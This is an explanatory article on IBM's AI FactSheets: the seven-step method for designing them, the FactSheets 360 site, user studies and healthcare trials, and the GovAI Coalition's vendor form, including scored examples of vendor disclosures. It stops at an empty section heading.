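# IBM's AI FactSheets after 2019: the seven-step method, FactSheets 360 and automated fact collection

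## What is an AI FactSheet, and why did developers find it hard to write one?

An AI FactSheet is a document that records how a team built, tested and deployed an AI model or service, and for what use. Each entry is a fact, such as the model's purpose, its training data or the conditions in which it performs poorly. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research first set out the idea in *FactSheets*. A journal version followed in 2019, and IBM's researchers later added a method for designing FactSheets, a public website and software that collects facts automatically.

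The FactSheet was modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a product's maker gives written assurance that the product meets a standard or regulation. Industries such as telecommunications and transport use these declarations. The supplier runs the tests itself, whereas certification requires an outside body to do the testing. Often no law requires the supplier to make a declaration.

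Arnold and colleagues wanted the same for AI services, and they sorted the contents of a FactSheet into purpose, basic performance, safety, security and provenance. Safety includes fairness, the ability to explain outputs, and how well the service performs when its input data differ from its training data. Security covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data. Provenance, which they also call lineage, is the record of which version of the service ran at what time, and which data and settings were used to train it.

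A service here is a function that customers call over the cloud, and it may contain several models. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, needs models to recognise speech, translate it and speak the result. Arnold and colleagues chose to document the whole service partly because safe components can combine into an unsafe system. They also saw a gap in expertise between the people who build these services, mostly data scientists, and the people who use them, mostly software developers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, which describes a single trained model in one or two pages, including its intended uses and its performance broken down by group. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the datasheet, which explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected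 it and what uses they recommend.

FactSheets were to be voluntary at first. In the journal version, Arnold and colleagues expected customers to favour suppliers who published them, and thought that third-party certification would probably make sense only for uses with very high stakes, regulated business processes and the public sector. Suppliers could answer "N/A" or "Proprietary", although a vendor that kept its fraud detection algorithm secret should still be able to name the class of algorithm. Arnold and colleagues admitted that completing a FactSheet "can be laborious", but hoped that most of the information would accumulate while a team built the service. The two sample FactSheets of 2018 described fictitious services, one for verifying fingerprints and one for finding trending topics on social media, so it was still unknown how the developers of a real model would fare with the same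 questions.

### Producers and consumers in the AI lifecycle

Developers found FactSheets hard to write partly because no single person sees a model through its whole life. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes four main roles in a typical AI lifecycle, which runs from the first business request to monitoring in use. A business owner asks for the model, states its purpose and sets the terms, such as how to measure success or how much bias is tolerable. A data scientist selects and transforms data, tries algorithms and tunes them until a candidate model meets those terms as well as possible. A model validator, who did not build the model, then tests it, sometimes on a different dataset. *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2021) adds that the validator may also build a "challenge"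 model to see whether something simpler and less risky would solve the same problem. If the validator approves the model, an AI operations engineer deploys it, monitors its performance and tells the others when it falls short.

Any of these people can be both a producer, who supplies facts, and a consumer, who reads a FactSheet to do a job or make a decision. A data scientist produces facts about training and consumes facts about the data from whoever assembled it. A validator reads what the data scientist wrote and produces test results for whoever decides whether to deploy the model. Some consumers are outside the lifecycle, such as a regulator, a loan officer who works with the model, or an applicant whose loan depends on it.

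### Six interviews and two writing sessions

The first follow-up study, *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019), looked mainly at FactSheet producers. When the researchers began it, they knew of no developers who routinely wrote such documents, and of no published research on the difficulties developers faced in writing or using them. Hind and colleagues later published the study in the extended abstracts of CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction.

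They first interviewed six data scientists, who had been in their current roles for between four months and twenty years. The six wanted FactSheets for different purposes. One had inherited a model that did badly on new test data and wanted to know how it had been built. Another had no access to the original data and hoped at least to compare its distribution with that of the new data. A third, an intern, wrote lengthy reports to justify a choice of model. A fourth needed to explain a model's performance to a business manager with no background in statistics. The other two wanted FactSheets linked to their tools. One imagined a summary of key facts inside the notebook, the file of code and notes used to develop the model, so that other researchers could reproduce the results. The other wanted suggested remedies whenever a test found a problem.

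Next, nine developers from IBM's wider organisation documented their own models, which varied in type and field of use. Each received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, adapted from the original proposal. The developers wrote for an imagined marketplace where customers search for, compare and choose models, and they could add or remove facts as they thought necessary. Some of the 39 questions are easy for anyone who knows the service ("What is this service about?"). Others require investigation, such as whether people had consented to the use of their data, how someone might attack or abuse the service, how it would perform on data unlike the training data, and what the plan was for a security breach.

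Six of the nine came back for a second session. This time each had an hour with one of the study's authors and only ten questions, a selection of those that had commonly recurred in the first session. They covered:

1. what the model is for
2. the domain its developers designed it for
3. the training data
4. the model itself
5. its inputs and outputs
6. its measured accuracy, bias, robustness and response to a shift in domain, plus any other suitable metric
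7. the test data
8. whether a user can get an explanation of its decisions
9. where it works particularly well
10. where, in the developer's experience, it works poorly

The short list has no separate questions about consent, the security of user data, misuse or testing by outsiders, each of which had its own questions on the long list.

When a developer had finished, the author went through the answers and asked for the reason behind each. Developers tended to follow the conventions of their own field. The developer of a translation model, for instance, thought it important to give a BLEU score, which specialists use to compare translation systems. Developers also left out information that a less informed reader would have needed, because they knew it too well to notice it. Hind and colleagues report that all six developers welcomed the shorter form but still found the task difficult and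 time-consuming. Length was therefore at most part of the difficulty, and how large a part is hard to judge, because the paper gives no completion times and the same developers had already practised on the long list.

### What made the writing hard

All nine developers, and every interviewee except the most senior, who had well-established work habits, thought FactSheets were valuable, but a substantial part of the appeal was the belief that software could capture much of what matters about a model. Software can compute a model's accuracy, but a person has to state what the model is for and where it shouldn't be used. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets for a related reason. They thought that filling one in by hand makes a dataset's creators reflect on their choices.

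Developers struggled partly because they had forgotten details of their work. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to find out how a data scientist had transformed the training data, even though the data scientist was available to help and the dataset was small (1,000 rows, with 25 columns reduced to 12). The search ended when the notebook containing the code turned up. Other developers could not recall which hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, they had tried before arriving at the final model. In *TechOps* (2025), a study of documentation templates for the European Union's AI Act, two participants did not understand why hyperparameters needed to be documented.

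Bias was harder to document because the developers did not realize that anything was missing. Most assumed that bias would not be an issue for their model and wrote that the question was not applicable, even when the researchers probed further and found that bias was possible. Hind and colleagues suspected that knowing about bias metrics would not fully solve this problem. A developer who knows the metrics might note that the training data contain no protected variable, such as race or sex, without checking for other variables that correlate with one. The original proposal accepted "N/A" as a valid answer, and a reader cannot tell whether the developer considered the question carefully before giving it.

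This finding is consistent with other research from the period. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that those published between 2019 and 2022 often described developers who had not recognised fairness as relevant to their work, including some who believed their work raised no such issues. More recent studies describe better-informed practitioners and more standardised documentation, but responsibility for writing it is still unclear, and practitioners still struggle to keep it current as models change quickly.

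Developers were also uneasy about recording facts that could reflect poorly on the origin of their data or on their testing, and several pointed out that details of data or models may be proprietary. They were often unsure how to tell customers enough without telling competitors too much. Later evidence suggests that lack of time matters more than these worries about disclosure, at least among people who publish openly. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 producers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About 65% said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model completely, and about 40% said the same of technical complexity. For trade secrets and competition, the figures were between 10% and 13%. A company that sells its models has more to protect than someone who gives them away, so the worry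 at IBM may still be typical of commercial suppliers.

Even developers who were willing to answer and remembered their work well found some questions hard. They struggled to specify the conditions beyond which nobody should use a model, and were often unsure how much detail to give about its structure. Many participants also wanted to compare FactSheets, which is difficult when there are many meaningful ways to measure fairness, robustness and even accuracy, and each developer picks a different one.

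### Writing for an unknown reader

How much detail a FactSheet needs depends on who will read it, and the developers mostly did not know who that would be. A testing team and an industry regulator have different knowledge and use the same FactSheet for different tasks. The problem is worse for a model in a shared catalogue, because its developer would have to foresee uses and misuses in fields where they have no experience.

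Hind and colleagues found two exceptions in their interviews. In human resources, they spoke to a member of a team that oversees the yearly update of models for staff retention and salary recommendations. A fixed set of people reviews and approves those models, each representing a business unit or a region, because labour law differs between countries. In financial services, experts described teams, separate from the original developers, that write documents of about 100 pages for particular regulators whose criteria are published or otherwise familiar. In both cases the writers know who will judge the document. The interviews are not enough to conclude that a known reader makes the writing easy, because the financial firms also assign people to do nothing else for a time, and the study did not compare the quality of their documents with that of the nine developers' FactSheets.

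The study was small, with nine FactSheet writers and six interviewees. All the writers and at least half the interviewees worked for IBM, and five of the seven authors had signed the original FactSheets proposal of 2018, so participants may have been polite about the value of FactSheets. Most findings are given as "several", "many" or "most" rather than as counts, and some rest on informal conversations with more than a dozen other people involved in building, testing or running AI systems. Hind and colleagues report no trial in which a consumer used a finished FactSheet for a real decision. The complaints are more credible than the praise, because colleagues had little reason to exaggerate them and outsiders have since had similar problems.

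One of these difficulties is that producers can record a fact where readers don't look for it. Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 consumers, people who build software with models from Hugging Face, and asked both groups where 20 types of information about a model belong. Their answers differed significantly on 16 of the 20. For example, 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README, the general introduction to a repository of files, while 38% of consumers expected them in the model card.

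A better questionnaire would not have closed this gap, because whoever writes the questions also has to guess what readers need. Producers cannot rely on consumers to tell them, because, as Richards and colleagues observed, consumers may not know what information they need until someone helps them think it through. The seven-step method that Richards and colleagues published in 2020 therefore starts with interviews of the people who will read the FactSheet.

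## How does IBM's seven-step method produce a FactSheet?

Richards and colleagues based the method on their experience of writing FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, whose uses included language translation, weather forecasting and predicting crop yields. A new group within the organisation, the FactSheets team, does the design work and interviews consumers and producers before anyone records a fact. The team's main product is a FactSheet template, the set of questions to be answered in each FactSheet. Richards and colleagues illustrate the steps with two invented characters: Priya, a data scientist who has built a model, and Carmen, a model validator who has to judge its quality, simplicity and risk.

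### From interviews to a template

In step one, the FactSheets team talks to Carmen. Richards and colleagues list fifteen questions to consider, beginning with what she does now, what decisions she will make with the FactSheet and which information matters most to her. About half of the questions concern how much she already knows. The team separately considers her knowledge of data science, the model's algorithms and the field where the model will be used, because a validator who is strong in statistics may still need help understanding what a particular input means in mortgage lending. The team learns what Carmen needs and which terms the FactSheet will have to define for her.

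Step two is a similar conversation with Priya. It goes better if she talks about one model, such as her most recent or an unusually difficult one, than about models in general. The team asks what she did that nobody else knows about, and which facts about the model or its field would not be obvious to others. It also asks whether she knows who will read her facts, and whether she and Carmen have ever discussed what Carmen needs. The result is a list of facts that Priya could record by hand or with software.

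Neither step has to take long. Richards and colleagues suggest finding one person in each role, talking to each for 30 minutes and adding people only where something is still unclear. Talking to Priya and Carmen together can save more time, since they may quickly agree on what is worth recording.

In step three the team writes the template, which Richards and colleagues consider the most important part of the work. The template sorts the facts into categories that make sense to Carmen. She might want all the accuracy figures under "Model Performance", and both the representativeness of the training data and the model's sensitivity to input changes under "Potential Sources of Error". The team then words each question so that Priya will give a short, relevant answer, and decides whether to show her a sample answer first. The team also uses the interviews to decide what to emphasise. One organisation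 may care much more about risk and compliance than about how its data scientists built a model, while another may need detailed questions about deliberate attacks.

In step four, the FactSheets team fills in the template itself, with help from people who know the model. The team then tries to read the result as Carmen would, checking whether she would understand the vocabulary and have every detail she needs to make her decision. This trial can expose badly worded questions before they take up Priya's and Carmen's time, though the team still needs to work further with both of them.

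### Real answers and real readers

In step five, the people who built and run the model, from the business owner to the operations engineer, answer the questions about their own part of its lifecycle. In a less structured organisation, whoever did most of the work writes the whole FactSheet. Richards and colleagues found that the template changes a lot at this stage, as some sections grow and others disappear. They advise bringing the FactSheet to a good standard before readers see it, so that their comments are useful.

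Carmen evaluates the completed FactSheet in step six. She and the team first agree on its purpose, and then she imagines using it in her actual work. If several roles will use the same FactSheet, the team holds a separate evaluation for each role.

Carmen first evaluates the content. She goes through the FactSheet item by item and points out anything missing, unnecessary or confusing, giving a reason each time and an example if she can. She also says whether the order makes sense, then ranks all the information by importance, including the items she found missing. Next, she goes through the FactSheet again to evaluate only its presentation. She says where a fact appears in a way she did not expect, describes or draws a better alternative, tries any interactive elements and judges whether the overall format suits her.

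Separating the two helps the team choose the right remedy. If Carmen cannot find out how accuracy differs between groups of borrowers, Priya may have to run another test. If the figures are there but hard to find in a paragraph, putting them in a table is enough. A group discussion of the results can also reveal confusion about who is responsible for what in the AI lifecycle.

Step six has two weaknesses as a test. Carmen only imagines using the FactSheet, so she can call a fact useful without having relied on it to approve or reject a model. Also, none of the suggested questions is about whether the facts are true, so a clear, well-organised FactSheet with a wrong accuracy figure could pass both evaluations.

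In step seven the team repeats the earlier steps to develop templates for other readers, such as regulators, outside review boards, sales staff or the customers of an AI service. Richards and colleagues expect this to go faster the second time. They concede that the method takes longer than having one person write a template alone, but argue that this shortcut loses more than it saves, because it leads to repeated requests for missing information and to tests that rest on wrong assumptions about the data. The 2020 paper has no figures for the extra time or for these losses.

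### One object detector, two templates

Richards and colleagues illustrate the method with a template for the Model Asset eXchange, IBM's open-source catalogue of models. The template's reader is a developer looking for a model to build into a larger service. Its ten questions cover the same subjects as the short list that developers filled in during Hind and colleagues' second writing session, so at least part of the template is older than the published method.

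The developer first checks whether a model suits the job by looking at its purpose, its intended domain and the conditions in which it performs well or badly. If it looks suitable, she uses the training data to see what kind of data she would need to retrain it, and the inputs and outputs to see how much work it would take to connect it to her application.

The completed example describes an object detector, which draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. It recognises 80 classes, such as person, bicycle and car, and learned them from COCO, a public collection of labelled images. Its mean average precision, a standard score for how well a model finds and labels objects, is 21 on a scale of 0 to 100.

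The longest part of the FactSheet covers robustness. IBM's testers distorted 100 images with blur, random noise and other effects at five levels of severity, and measured how much the model's output changed. One of their measures, set stability, is the number of labels shared by the original and distorted images divided by the number of different labels across both. In one example, the model detected a person and a teddy bear in the original but a person and a dog in the distorted copy. The two images shared one label out of three, so set stability was 0.33. The number of boxes did not change and their areas overlapped almost completely (0.94), so the model would have looked stable without the label-based measure. Even at the lowest severity, random noise and some kinds of blur cut stability to about 50%. The model also did poorly against a simple deliberate attack.

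The FactSheet openly records that no one evaluated domain shift, and that the evidence on bias covers only gender and comes from a study of image captioning, a related task. This is more useful to a reader than the bare "not applicable" that many developers wrote about bias in the earlier study.

Richards and colleagues then imagine that the developer has built the detector into a service for a city. Residents photograph damaged property with their phones, and the service finds the objects in the picture and classifies the damage as, for example, graffiti, broken glass or an open hydrant. A repair crew uses the phone's GPS position to find the location. The city's AI ethics review board must decide whether to allow the service. The table compares the developer's template with the published part of the board's template.

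| Subject | Template for the model catalogue | Template for the review board (partial) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is this model for? | What does this service do? |
| Domain | Which domain did its developers design it for? | No question |
| Training data | Describe them, if appropriate | Describe them in detail, with their distributions |
| Test data | Describe them | Describe them in detail, with their distributions |
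| Model | Describe it, if appropriate | Which classes of model does the service use? |
| Inputs and outputs | What are they? | No question |
| Performance | Give metrics for accuracy, bias, robustness and domain shift | No question |
| Good conditions | When does the model do particularly well? | No question |
| Poor conditions | When does it perform poorly, in your experience? | What kinds of input will it handle poorly? |
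| Bias and fairness | Only as a performance metric | Describe all possible issues, even if the training data contain no protected attributes |
| Explanations | Can a user get an explanation of a decision? | No question |
| Data handling | No question | Describe the protocols in detail |
| Data protection law | No question | Describe compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in detail |

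The board's questions are about the service it judges. The detector's 80 classes do not include graffiti or broken glass, so another component has to classify the damage, and the board needs to know about that component too. It does not need the architecture of either, because the class of model is enough to place the service on a general scale of risk. Nor does it need the inputs and outputs, which matter to someone writing code around the model.

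The questions about distributions are there because residents are not trained photographers. They will send dark, cluttered pictures taken at odd angles, and the usual test images for this kind of model may include too few of those. The detector's FactSheet lists poor lighting and partly cut-off objects among the conditions in which it performs poorly. The developer would treat this as a limitation to work around, but the board may refuse permission because of it.

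The catalogue template doesn't cover privacy because the catalogue offers a model without any residents' data. Once the service is running, a photograph sent from a phone could probably be traced to the phone's owner, so the board wants to know how the city will handle the photograph and, in the European Union, whether that handling is lawful.

The wording on bias differs most. Richards and colleagues point out that crowded streets may make damage harder to detect, which would lead the city to send more repair crews to affluent areas with emptier streets. A developer could easily conclude that bias is not an issue, because a picture of a broken window doesn't record anyone's race or income. The phrase about protected attributes makes the question harder to dismiss.

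The board's template is less well tested than the developer's. IBM used the developer's catalogue template for real models, but the city and its review board are imaginary. The published part of the board's template has no question about accuracy, and a real board might well add one.

### The FactSheets 360 website

IBM launched FactSheets 360 in July 2020 to show other organisations how to do this work. According to IBM's *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, the site offered the method, an approach to governing models through the AI lifecycle, example FactSheets, research papers and other resources. It also showed three formats for a FactSheet: the full document, a short table of key facts, and a set of slides that someone might present to a review board.

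In November 2020 the site had six examples, which Piorkowski, González and colleagues used in a study of documentation quality, *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (2020). The examples described an audio classifier, a breast cancer detector, an image caption generator, the object detector, a text sentiment classifier and a weather forecaster. Each was 5 to 13 printed pages long, and all six contained the same set of facts. They therefore showed how one template can be used for very different models, but not how the content changes for different readers, which is the main point of the method.

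OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) describes how IBM made the audio classifier's FactSheet. IBM drafted it from interviews with the data scientists who had built the model, then refined it over several rounds with help from experts in the field and possible users. The process took about a week of effort. The City of San José later adapted this example for its AI vendor form. The city's sample includes an entry on how often the supplier updates the model and what happens to customers who do not want the new version. IBM's set of facts had no such entry, though a city signing a contract has good reason to want one.

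### What changed in 2021

The version that Richards and colleagues published in the *IEEE Data Engineering Bulletin* in 2021 keeps the seven steps but leaves out the two templates. Its main addition is participatory design, in which people affected by a model, such as loan applicants or patients, help design the template. Richards and colleagues argue that people who have experienced marginalisation are better placed to spot potential harms, so their help will make the template more comprehensive. In the city example, residents of the crowded streets might have raised the problem with repairs before any engineer thought of it.

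This addition is a single paragraph of further guidance. The seven steps include no instructions on how to find such people, whether to pay them or what to do when they disagree with the organisation. An organisation could follow all seven steps without speaking to anyone outside its own staff.

The 2021 version also reports early trials with three IBM teams, in which a complete FactSheet took up to 24 working hours. Its claims are more modest than those of the 2020 version, whose abstract said the method "will accelerate the broader adoption" of transparent documentation. The 2021 version says the method "may help foster" the creation of such documentation.

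### Should every FactSheet have the same questions?

The 2019 proposal by Arnold and colleagues suggested one comprehensive set of items for suppliers to declare. Richards and colleagues later concluded from their two dozen models that "one size does not fit all". A validator needs details of how the data scientist selected and cleaned the data, whereas a business owner wants to know whether the deployed model meets the business's needs. A company in a regulated industry may need a very long FactSheet, while a start-up selling a small component may need only a statement of purpose, inputs and outputs.

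Differences between FactSheets cause problems for anyone who has to read them from many organisations. A buyer cannot easily compare two suppliers who answered different questions, and a regulator cannot tell whether a fact was left out because it was irrelevant or because it was unfavourable. The tension between flexibility and consistency also appears in an IBM statement that called the FactSheet concept "very flexible" and urged governments to help build consensus on "clear and consistent standards" for AI documentation.

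Documentation without a common format is very hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and 100 Hugging Face model cards. They counted 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. These documents were not FactSheets, and nothing suggests that their writers had interviewed readers first. Much of the variation probably arose because writers chose their own headings. A shared vocabulary could reduce it while still letting writers add questions for a particular reader.

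Richards and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect standards to emerge eventually and to be useful for some purposes, as nutrition labels are. They apply their slogan only to documents more detailed than such short labels. They do not expect different organisations to settle on the same template. The method is meant for people within one organisation, who can agree on a template.

Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024) reach a similar compromise in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, where CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. They also hold that no single approach fits every case, but they propose a base set of information for all datasets, models and systems, in a standard format wherever possible. This base includes intended use and, for datasets, the source and licence. Beyond it, they would standardise within each field. Software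 that looks for cancer in medical images should report its sensitivity, the share of real cancers it finds, because missing a cancer is so harmful. For a spam filter, overall accuracy may be the better measure, since losing a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. Different readers could have separate versions, or one document with a summary followed by technical detail.

Chmielinski and colleagues use FactSheets as their example of customised documentation that is hard to compare. Their example of standardised documentation is the Dataset Nutrition Label, whose standard questions make comparison easier but are not all relevant to every kind of data. Their criticism of FactSheets is credible because one of the co-authors, Michael Hind of IBM, helped write the seven-step method. Several other co-authors belong to the Data Nutrition Project and are just as open about the label's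 limits.

The two templates for the object detector suggest that a common base is feasible. Both cover purpose, training data, test data, the kind of model, poor conditions and bias, though their readers have little else in common. A regulator could require those six subjects everywhere and leave the rest to the FactSheets team. This would make documents easier to search, but it would not make every figure comparable. The object detector's FactSheet gives its mean average precision as 21, while the audio classifier's, in San José's version, gives 0.357. These figures are on different scales, and even converting them would not show which model is better, because one finds objects in pictures and the other labels sounds.

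CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since proposed an early draft of a voluntary standard for documenting AI datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, welcomed the effort but asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. A standard for datasets and models alone would cover the object detector, but not the repair service that the city's review board has to judge.

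## Do the resulting documents give readers what they need?

In November 2020, Piorkowski and colleagues asked 35 people who build AI models to rate parts of the six FactSheets on IBM's website. They first needed a definition of quality. They drew on research into software documentation and on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which are to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. This gave them nine dimensions for judging a fact:

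- completeness: no information is missing
- conciseness: the fact keeps to its content and conveys it efficiently
- relevance: it answers the question it belongs to
- supporting evidence: it backs up any claim that needs evidence
- vocabulary choice: its terms suit the intended reader
- clarity: nothing in it is ambiguous or incomprehensible
- structure: the information comes in a logical order
- representation: the format, such as text, graph or table, suits the content
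- navigability: a reader can easily find the information of interest

### Ratings of IBM's own examples

Each participant rated between three and five facts from one FactSheet. Piorkowski and colleagues converted the four possible ratings, from "very poor" to "very good", into scores between −2 and 2. They used only the facts about purpose, the model, training data, performance and poor conditions. This produced 125 ratings of 30 facts, or about four per fact.

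Most average scores were positive. The object detector's training data scored especially well, between 1.5 and 1.8 on every dimension. The clearest weakness was the evidence given for the conditions in which a model performs poorly. On this dimension the text sentiment classifier scored −1.4 (five raters), the breast cancer detector −1.0 (three raters) and the weather forecaster −0.8 (four raters). The object detector and the audio classifier scored 0.7 and 0.8, and the image caption generator had too few ratings to report. One likely reason is that the question in IBM's catalogue template about when a model performs poorly includes the words "in your experience", so a developer can answer with an impression instead of a test result, which is not enough for someone deciding whether to use a breast cancer detector.

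Most participants found the nine dimensions useful, especially completeness (28 votes) and supporting evidence (27). Fourteen proposed further dimensions, including whether a fact is correct and whether a reader can trust it. None of the nine directly covers correctness or trust, and the raters could not have judged either because they saw only the text. All the raters were experienced model builders, so their scores don't show how well a regulator or a loan officer would understand the same facts.

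### A 20-minute writing test

Piorkowski and colleagues then tested whether help beforehand leads to better facts. They recruited 19 people who had recently finished a model and gave each 20 minutes to write one of the same five facts. All 19 wrote for Carmen, who in this experiment had six months' experience in data science and none with neural networks. Seven worked unaided. Six first looked at FactSheets from the website. The other six first answered four questions from the seven-step method: what information matters most, what Carmen will ask, which terms she will need defined, and what the writer knows that others may not.

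Three people with experience of writing FactSheets, one of them a co-author of the paper, judged the results. Some facts were far too difficult for Carmen. One writer gave a model's purpose in a single sentence about nodes and their neighbours, and another described a blackjack program in terms only a specialist would follow. No group wrote only good facts, and there was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dimension. If anything, the people who had answered the four questions did slightly worse.

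This is a weak test of the method as a whole. With 19 writers spread over three groups and five subjects, each group averaged little more than one writer per subject, and their models ranged from linear regressions to neural networks. Differences between writers could easily have hidden a moderate effect. Even the unaided group had a description of Carmen, which is part of the help the method offers. The test also left out the method's central steps, since nobody interviewed a real reader, designed a template or revised a draft after complaints. The result does count against the simpler idea that giving data scientists a few questions about the reader will produce better documents straight away.

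### Four healthcare models

*Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) reports a fuller trial, in which staff at an organisation that makes AI for healthcare applied the method to four models over three months. The first is a set of models that helps investigators of fraud in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, find relevant passages in insurance policies. The second, already in its 21st version, predicts the relative risk of death during a hospital stay. The third predicts surgical complications, and the fourth identifies groups of people whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did. Only the fraud and mortality models had finished FactSheets by the end of the study.

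The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people. Ten interviews were with consumers of the two finished FactSheets, and seven were with members of the FactSheets teams, one of whom spoke about two models. The team members, mostly data scientists, had no training in designing for users. They gave these answers about the method:

| Did the method help to ... | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
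| make documentation more consistent? | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| evaluate how useful documentation is? | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| identify new documentation needs? | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| create useful documentation? | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| improve documentation practices? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| identify new consumers? | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Consistency improved mainly because the facts were now in one place, after years of being scattered across documents and old spreadsheets. Any single, well-kept document might have had the same effect, even without interviews.

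A mistake by the fraud team is better evidence that the interviews are useful. One of its data scientists skipped step one to save time and filled in a FactSheet based on an example from IBM's website. The team then realised that much of it was wrong for its readers and rewrote a large part. After that, the teams talked to consumers first. They also discovered facts they had never recorded, such as regulatory requirements and how mature a model was.

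The other teams started from the fraud team's template and needed few changes, although their models were very different. Piorkowski and colleagues call this pattern "base plus extensions". The base contains facts that nearly every FactSheet needs, such as purpose, training data, and inputs and outputs. The extensions included the medical area that a model covers and, for models close to sale, what sets it apart from competing products. This supports the case for a common base, though all four models came from one organisation. One team member had asked for a minimum set of fields to start from, which the method does not provide.

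### The cost in hours

Each team member spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet, including meetings. Two people spent a combined 39 hours on the fraud models (15 and 24), and three people spent a combined 33 hours on the mortality model. These totals exclude the consumers' time. Reusing the template didn't make the work quick, as one data scientist still spent 24 hours on a draft FactSheet for the surgical model.

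The upper limit matches that of the early IBM trials Richards and colleagues reported in 2021, where collecting consumer feedback and revising the content took about half the time. The two reports may partly describe the same work. If the 2021 figure is also per person, a FactSheet with several authors takes more total time than that figure. The 39 hours for the fraud models are about a working week, as was the time IBM needed for the audio classifier on its website.

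Whether producing a FactSheet adds much work depends on what the organisation did before. Consumers expected to save time because they would no longer have to search through several documents or call a meeting to learn the basics about a model. But nobody measured the hours saved, so it is unknown when a FactSheet saves more time than it takes to produce.

### What each reader still missed

The ten consumers gave the FactSheets high marks for completeness, evidence, vocabulary and other qualities. Nine of them preferred the FactSheet to their earlier documentation, and the tenth already knew the existing documents for the mortality model. Everyone except a domain expert, a consultant and a database administrator found something missing.

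| Reader | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|
| Product manager | Where the model is already in use, its customers, its price |
| Regulatory specialist | Known risks, steps taken to reduce them, costs and benefits of deployment |
| Customer-facing employee (fraud models) | How to relate the metrics to the business problem |
| Business analyst | Which scores are good and which are bad |
| Researcher | Data sources, data cleaning, definitions of bias and explainability |
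| Data scientist | Past evaluations, customer feedback, ways to improve the model |
| Customer-facing employee (mortality model) | An evaluation for the particular customer |

The most serious gap is the regulatory specialist's, because people in this role need to know about known risks before anything else. Step one already includes questions about risk, potential harm and what a reader needs to assess them, so a thorough first interview should have revealed this need. The teams went through only about two rounds of feedback, and they may also have left things out to keep the document short. A reader can rate a FactSheet highly and still lack the information to judge whether a model is safe to use.

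All three researchers had helped to write the method, and they had no comparison group that used a ready-made template or only tidied up its old documents. The consumers commented on FactSheets in half-hour interviews, and nobody observed them making a decision with one. They also worked for the organisation that made the models. The researchers interviewed no patients, nor anyone whom a fraud investigation might affect, although the 2021 version of the method recommends involving such people.

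### A FactSheet for sellers

The producers and consumers in the healthcare study were colleagues, unlike a public agency and the company that sells it an AI system. When the City of San José asked companies about privacy and their use of data in 2023, they were hesitant to answer. The city shared the problem with other agencies, and about 50 came to the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition. In March 2024 the coalition published the GovAI FactSheet, a form for vendors to complete while an agency is deciding what to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the form and the coalition's standard contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI, and disclosed that one of its authors worked for San José.

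The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* is modeled on FactSheets 360, according to a footnote in the form. It covers all ten subjects of IBM's catalogue template and adds questions a buyer would ask, such as whether the vendor obtained its training data legally and how an agency can report bias. A later version, the Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, also covers data protection and no longer mentions IBM.

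The GovAI Coalition grew from just over 150 agencies in March 2024 to more than 850 in August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Some agencies have their own copies of the form, such as Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, which still credits IBM. Vendors have been slower to complete it. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) set a target of 100 completed FactSheets in a shared registry by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. Five months after the second deadline, the coalition reported "50+". More vendors may have sent the form directly to an agency.

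### What vendors wrote

For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed forms using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, in which 1 means minimal disclosure and 3 means substantive disclosure. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at describing what their system is for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. According to techbetter, in *New research*, a newsletter by one of the study's authors, a vendor earned this score by naming both specific tasks and unsuitable or untested uses. So these 16 forms gave buyers some information about the system's limits.

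The vendors disclosed much less about training data. Twenty-two forms scored 1, including one in which the vendor mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Ten scored 2, usually because the vendor named the type of data but not its source or the people it represented.

The answers on performance were worse still. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a metric. None of the 39 scored 3. Where vendors gave a figure, they rarely described the test behind it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is hard to interpret without knowing what the questions were. Another said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. A manager would want to know this, but it doesn't show how many of the faster reports contain errors.

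IBM was more candid about failures and missing tests in its object detector FactSheet, but it was offering that model in an open-source catalogue and did not need the document to win a contract.

### What changes when the writer is a seller

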